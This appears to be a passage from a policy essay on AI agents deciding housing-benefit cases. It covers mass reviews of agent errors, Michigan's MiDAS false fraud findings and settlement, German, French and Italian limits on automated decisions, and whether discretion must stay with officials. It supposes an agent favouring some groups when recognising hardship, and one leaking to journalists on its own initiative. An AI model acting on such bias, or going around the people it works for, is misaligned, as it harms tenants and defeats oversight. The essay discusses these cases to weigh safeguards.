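3. Officials search the stored register data for people with an extra wage payment, and the log for those whose extra payment the agent counted as regular.
4. The agency suspends collection for everyone the search finds.
5. Officials check each case, and ask the tenant or the employer only where the records leave doubt.
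6. The agency reverses the wrong decisions with all their effects, and tells people who never complained.

Suppose step 3 finds 1,600 households, of which 1,000 have false debts and 600 have an extra payment that does recur. At 15 minutes per household, checking them takes 400 hours, or two working weeks for five officials, which is modest compared with €630,000 in false debts.

The records must make such a search possible. The agency needs the original register data as well as the agent's labels, links from each fact to the actions based on it, and a way to suspend or reverse many debts at once. It should not delete these records while a pattern of errors might still be discovered. Other agencies may use the same model with similar instructions, and only the vendor knows who they are, so contracts should oblige the vendor to warn them.

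### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency had to carry out a search of this kind after an automated system accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) opened to claimants in October 2013. It was hand-coded, and the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) describes how it followed logic trees. When MiDAS flagged a claim, it sent the person a questionnaire. Failing to return it or choosing certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud.

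The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) gives two examples. Teddy Broe missed the agency's messages because they went to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended. The agency then demanded more than $8,000 from him. It demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman in December 2014. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. It declared its findings void in September 2015, three weeks after he filed a class action.

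The figure most often quoted about MiDAS is an error rate of 93%. It comes from a partial review that found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The full review is more informative. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives these results for people who had not appealed:

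| Who made the finding of fraud | Cases | Share reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, followed by an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, there were about 44,000 reversals, or 70%. The agency says that in most of these cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. The rates therefore measure false accusations of fraud, and many of the accused did owe money. But the accusations carried penalties, and in 2017 the state also dropped criminal charges against 186 people (Michigan Radio, 2017).

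The second row matters for any agency that hopes a human reviewer will be enough. Partway through the review of those cases, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of the reversals to one practice. The agency had averaged people's wages over a whole quarter to show that they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. Robodebt used the same kind of averaging. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice, and reviewers reversed such cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures. That rule is fair for doubtful cases because it does not hold missing evidence against the accused.

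Ordinary appeals would not have exposed the scale of the problem. They resolved 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, and the agency reviewed the other 62,784 only after a congressman and the federal government became involved. It then began refunding more than $20.8 million. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) lists raising revenue among the state's aims for MiDAS, so the agency had some reason not to look for its own mistakes.

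Compensation took much longer. An appeals court dismissed Bauserman's class action in 2017, ruling that he had filed it too late, and the state's supreme court revived it in 2019. In July 2022 the same court ruled, four to three, that people can claim damages from the state when it violates their rights under Michigan's constitution and no other adequate remedy exists. The majority reasoned that a right without a remedy is only "a hope or a wish". It assumed for this purpose that the claimants' allegations were true. No trial tested them, because the state agreed that October to pay $20 million.

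A judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued. Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers' *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval* says that more than 3,000 people share the money, an average of less than $6,700 each. MiDAS had accused about 40,000 people. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the settlement covers only people whose wages or other assets were seized on or after 9 March 2015, six months before the lawsuit began.

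The officials faced few consequences. The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, moved to "special projects" in January 2017, the Associated Press (2017) reported. In a separate federal lawsuit, the Sixth Circuit ruled in June 2023 that she and another supervisor did not have to pay damages. American officials are personally liable only if they violate clearly established law, and the court found no precedent showing that it was unlawful to treat the four remaining claimants as the agency had. These claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal months or years before the state took any money. Under this rule, officials face little risk of personal liability when they introduce a kind of system that courts have not yet considered. The contractors who developed MiDAS settled in January 2024 (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*).

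When the court approved the class action settlement, the agency's new director said that the lawsuit had "pointed out the limitations of our existing computer system" and promised a replacement. Her statement, in Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), does not mention the agency's own choices. The claimants' lawyer did mention them, blaming "the use of algorithms instead of people". MiDAS had limitations, but people had decided to average wages and to treat an unanswered questionnaire as fraud, and a replacement system could have applied the same rules.

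Retiring MiDAS did not protect anyone from false accusations, because the system had stopped deciding fraud cases by itself more than 11 years earlier. In August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency switched off that one function and left fraud findings to trained staff. It launched the replacement system for claimants on 9 November 2026.

### Decisions that the law keeps from machines

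Michigan stopped its software from making one kind of decision after the damage was done. Some legal systems prohibit software from making certain kinds of decisions before any damage occurs. This is the strongest consequence available, because it applies however well a particular agent performs.

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose what to do once the legal conditions are met, for example whether to waive a debt. It has a margin of judgement when the law lets it assess whether a condition is met, as when an examiner marks an exam, and courts can review that assessment only to a limited extent.

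The section's wording would not have stopped an agent from deciding Ms K.'s case. "Regular monthly income" is vague, but a court can decide for itself what the phrase means, so the agency has no margin of judgement. German housing benefit in fact falls under a separate rule in the Social Code. It allows full automation unless a case gives reason for an official to handle it, and it requires the authority to consider relevant facts the person provides that the automatic procedure would miss. If Ms K. sent a note about her back pay, the authority would have to consider it. Both provisions cover only fully automated decisions, so an agency might try to avoid them by having an official click "approve".

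France lets a public body base a decision about an individual solely on an algorithm only if the body understands how the algorithm works. Its Constitutional Council upheld the law allowing such decisions in June 2018, but attached conditions. The body must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to them. An algorithm that can revise its own rules therefore cannot be the sole basis of a decision unless the body controls and validates the revisions. The same ban applies to any algorithm whose workings are secret and cannot be disclosed.

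A fixed version of a language model does not change between cases, so an agent built on one might pass that part of the test. An agent that writes its own notes on past cases and applies them to later ones probably would not, unless someone approved the notes. A vendor's unannounced update raises much the same concern. But the duty to explain in detail is the greater obstacle, because it applies even to a model that never changes, and nobody can reliably say why a large model classified a payment as it did.

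In 2019, Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, ruled on software that had assigned teachers to schools, in some cases far from where they had asked to work. The court's principle of knowability gives people a right to learn that an algorithm decided their case and how it worked, in terms they can understand. The court would not let vendors invoke confidentiality, because a company that supplies tools for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency that such power requires. Under the principle of non-exclusivity, a human must be able to check the algorithm's result and confirm or reject it.

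The Italian court saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to non-discretionary decisions. An Italian agency could therefore let software propose which debts to waive, provided an official could really overrule it. In Germany, section 35a would stop an authority from leaving the same choice to a machine.

### Whether discretion must stay with people

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, by Schmitz and Bryson, includes two arguments for keeping discretion with officials. One is that nobody can write instructions for every situation, so someone has to fill the gaps. This argument gets weaker as models get better at unfamiliar cases. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence*, by Arvind Salem, mentions an Arkansas algorithm that cut an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". Any caseworker would have seen that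 this was absurd, but a current language model very likely would too.

The other argument is that a bureaucracy needs staff with varied moral outlooks. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* cites the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who compares AI systems to one type of official, the indifferent one. Schmitz and Bryson fear that an administration run largely by such systems would be less able to resist extreme policies. Improving the models does not solve this problem, since a very capable model can still treat every tenant in the country with the same indifference. However, variety among officials can also mean that similar cases are decided differently. The Dutch official who cut a girl's grant because she could sew was using his discretion, and a colleague might have paid her in full.

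An agent with good records may be easier to examine than an official, because an agency can change the facts of a case and see whether the agent decides differently. Caputo expects AI to help courts and legislatures test the assumptions and evidence behind a decision, whereas now they often just confirm that a paper trail exists. He also suggests, more speculatively, that AI research may allow kinds of verification that are impossible with human administrators.

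The Regulatory Review article concedes that officials are opaque too, and that courts deal with this by checking the procedure instead of the official's reasoning. Salem argues that courts tolerate this opacity only because government needs fallible people, and that they should not extend the tolerance to AI, which government can do without. Officials also swear an oath, have legal protection if they report wrongdoing, and work under freedom of information laws.

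The last of these safeguards can also cover an agent, since its logs are probably public records. The point about necessity assumes that doing without AI harms no one, but a tenant might wait eight months for an official to consider her hardship. Whistleblower protection is the safeguard that an agent cannot replace. An official told to refuse every waiver before the end of the budget year can tell a journalist, but governments are unlikely to want an agent that would do so on its own initiative.

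An agent can be easy to examine without being able to answer for its decisions. Tests on altered cases can reveal that it favours familiar surnames, but they cannot settle whether a sick parent deserves a waiver more than a student does. The law leaves that choice open, so evidence such as a payslip cannot prove the decision wrong, and the person refused can only ask somebody to defend it. An official can be asked in public to defend the choice as her own and to reconsider it.

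A compromise would let the agent grant waivers and send every possible refusal to an official, so nobody would be refused without a human decision. But if the agent recognised hardship more readily in some groups than in others, its bias would still affect how long tenants waited, with some getting relief in minutes and others after months. The agency would have to compare waiting times between groups as well as results.

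The line should therefore depend on whether a forum could show that a decision was wrong. The question of whether €525 was back pay has a correct answer, and an agency could return it to an agent once the agent had passed its tests. But if Ms K. really owed the €630 and asked the agency to waive it because she was about to lose her flat, an official should decide. The agent should gather the records of her rent arrears, the medical letters and the landlord's deadline for the official to read.
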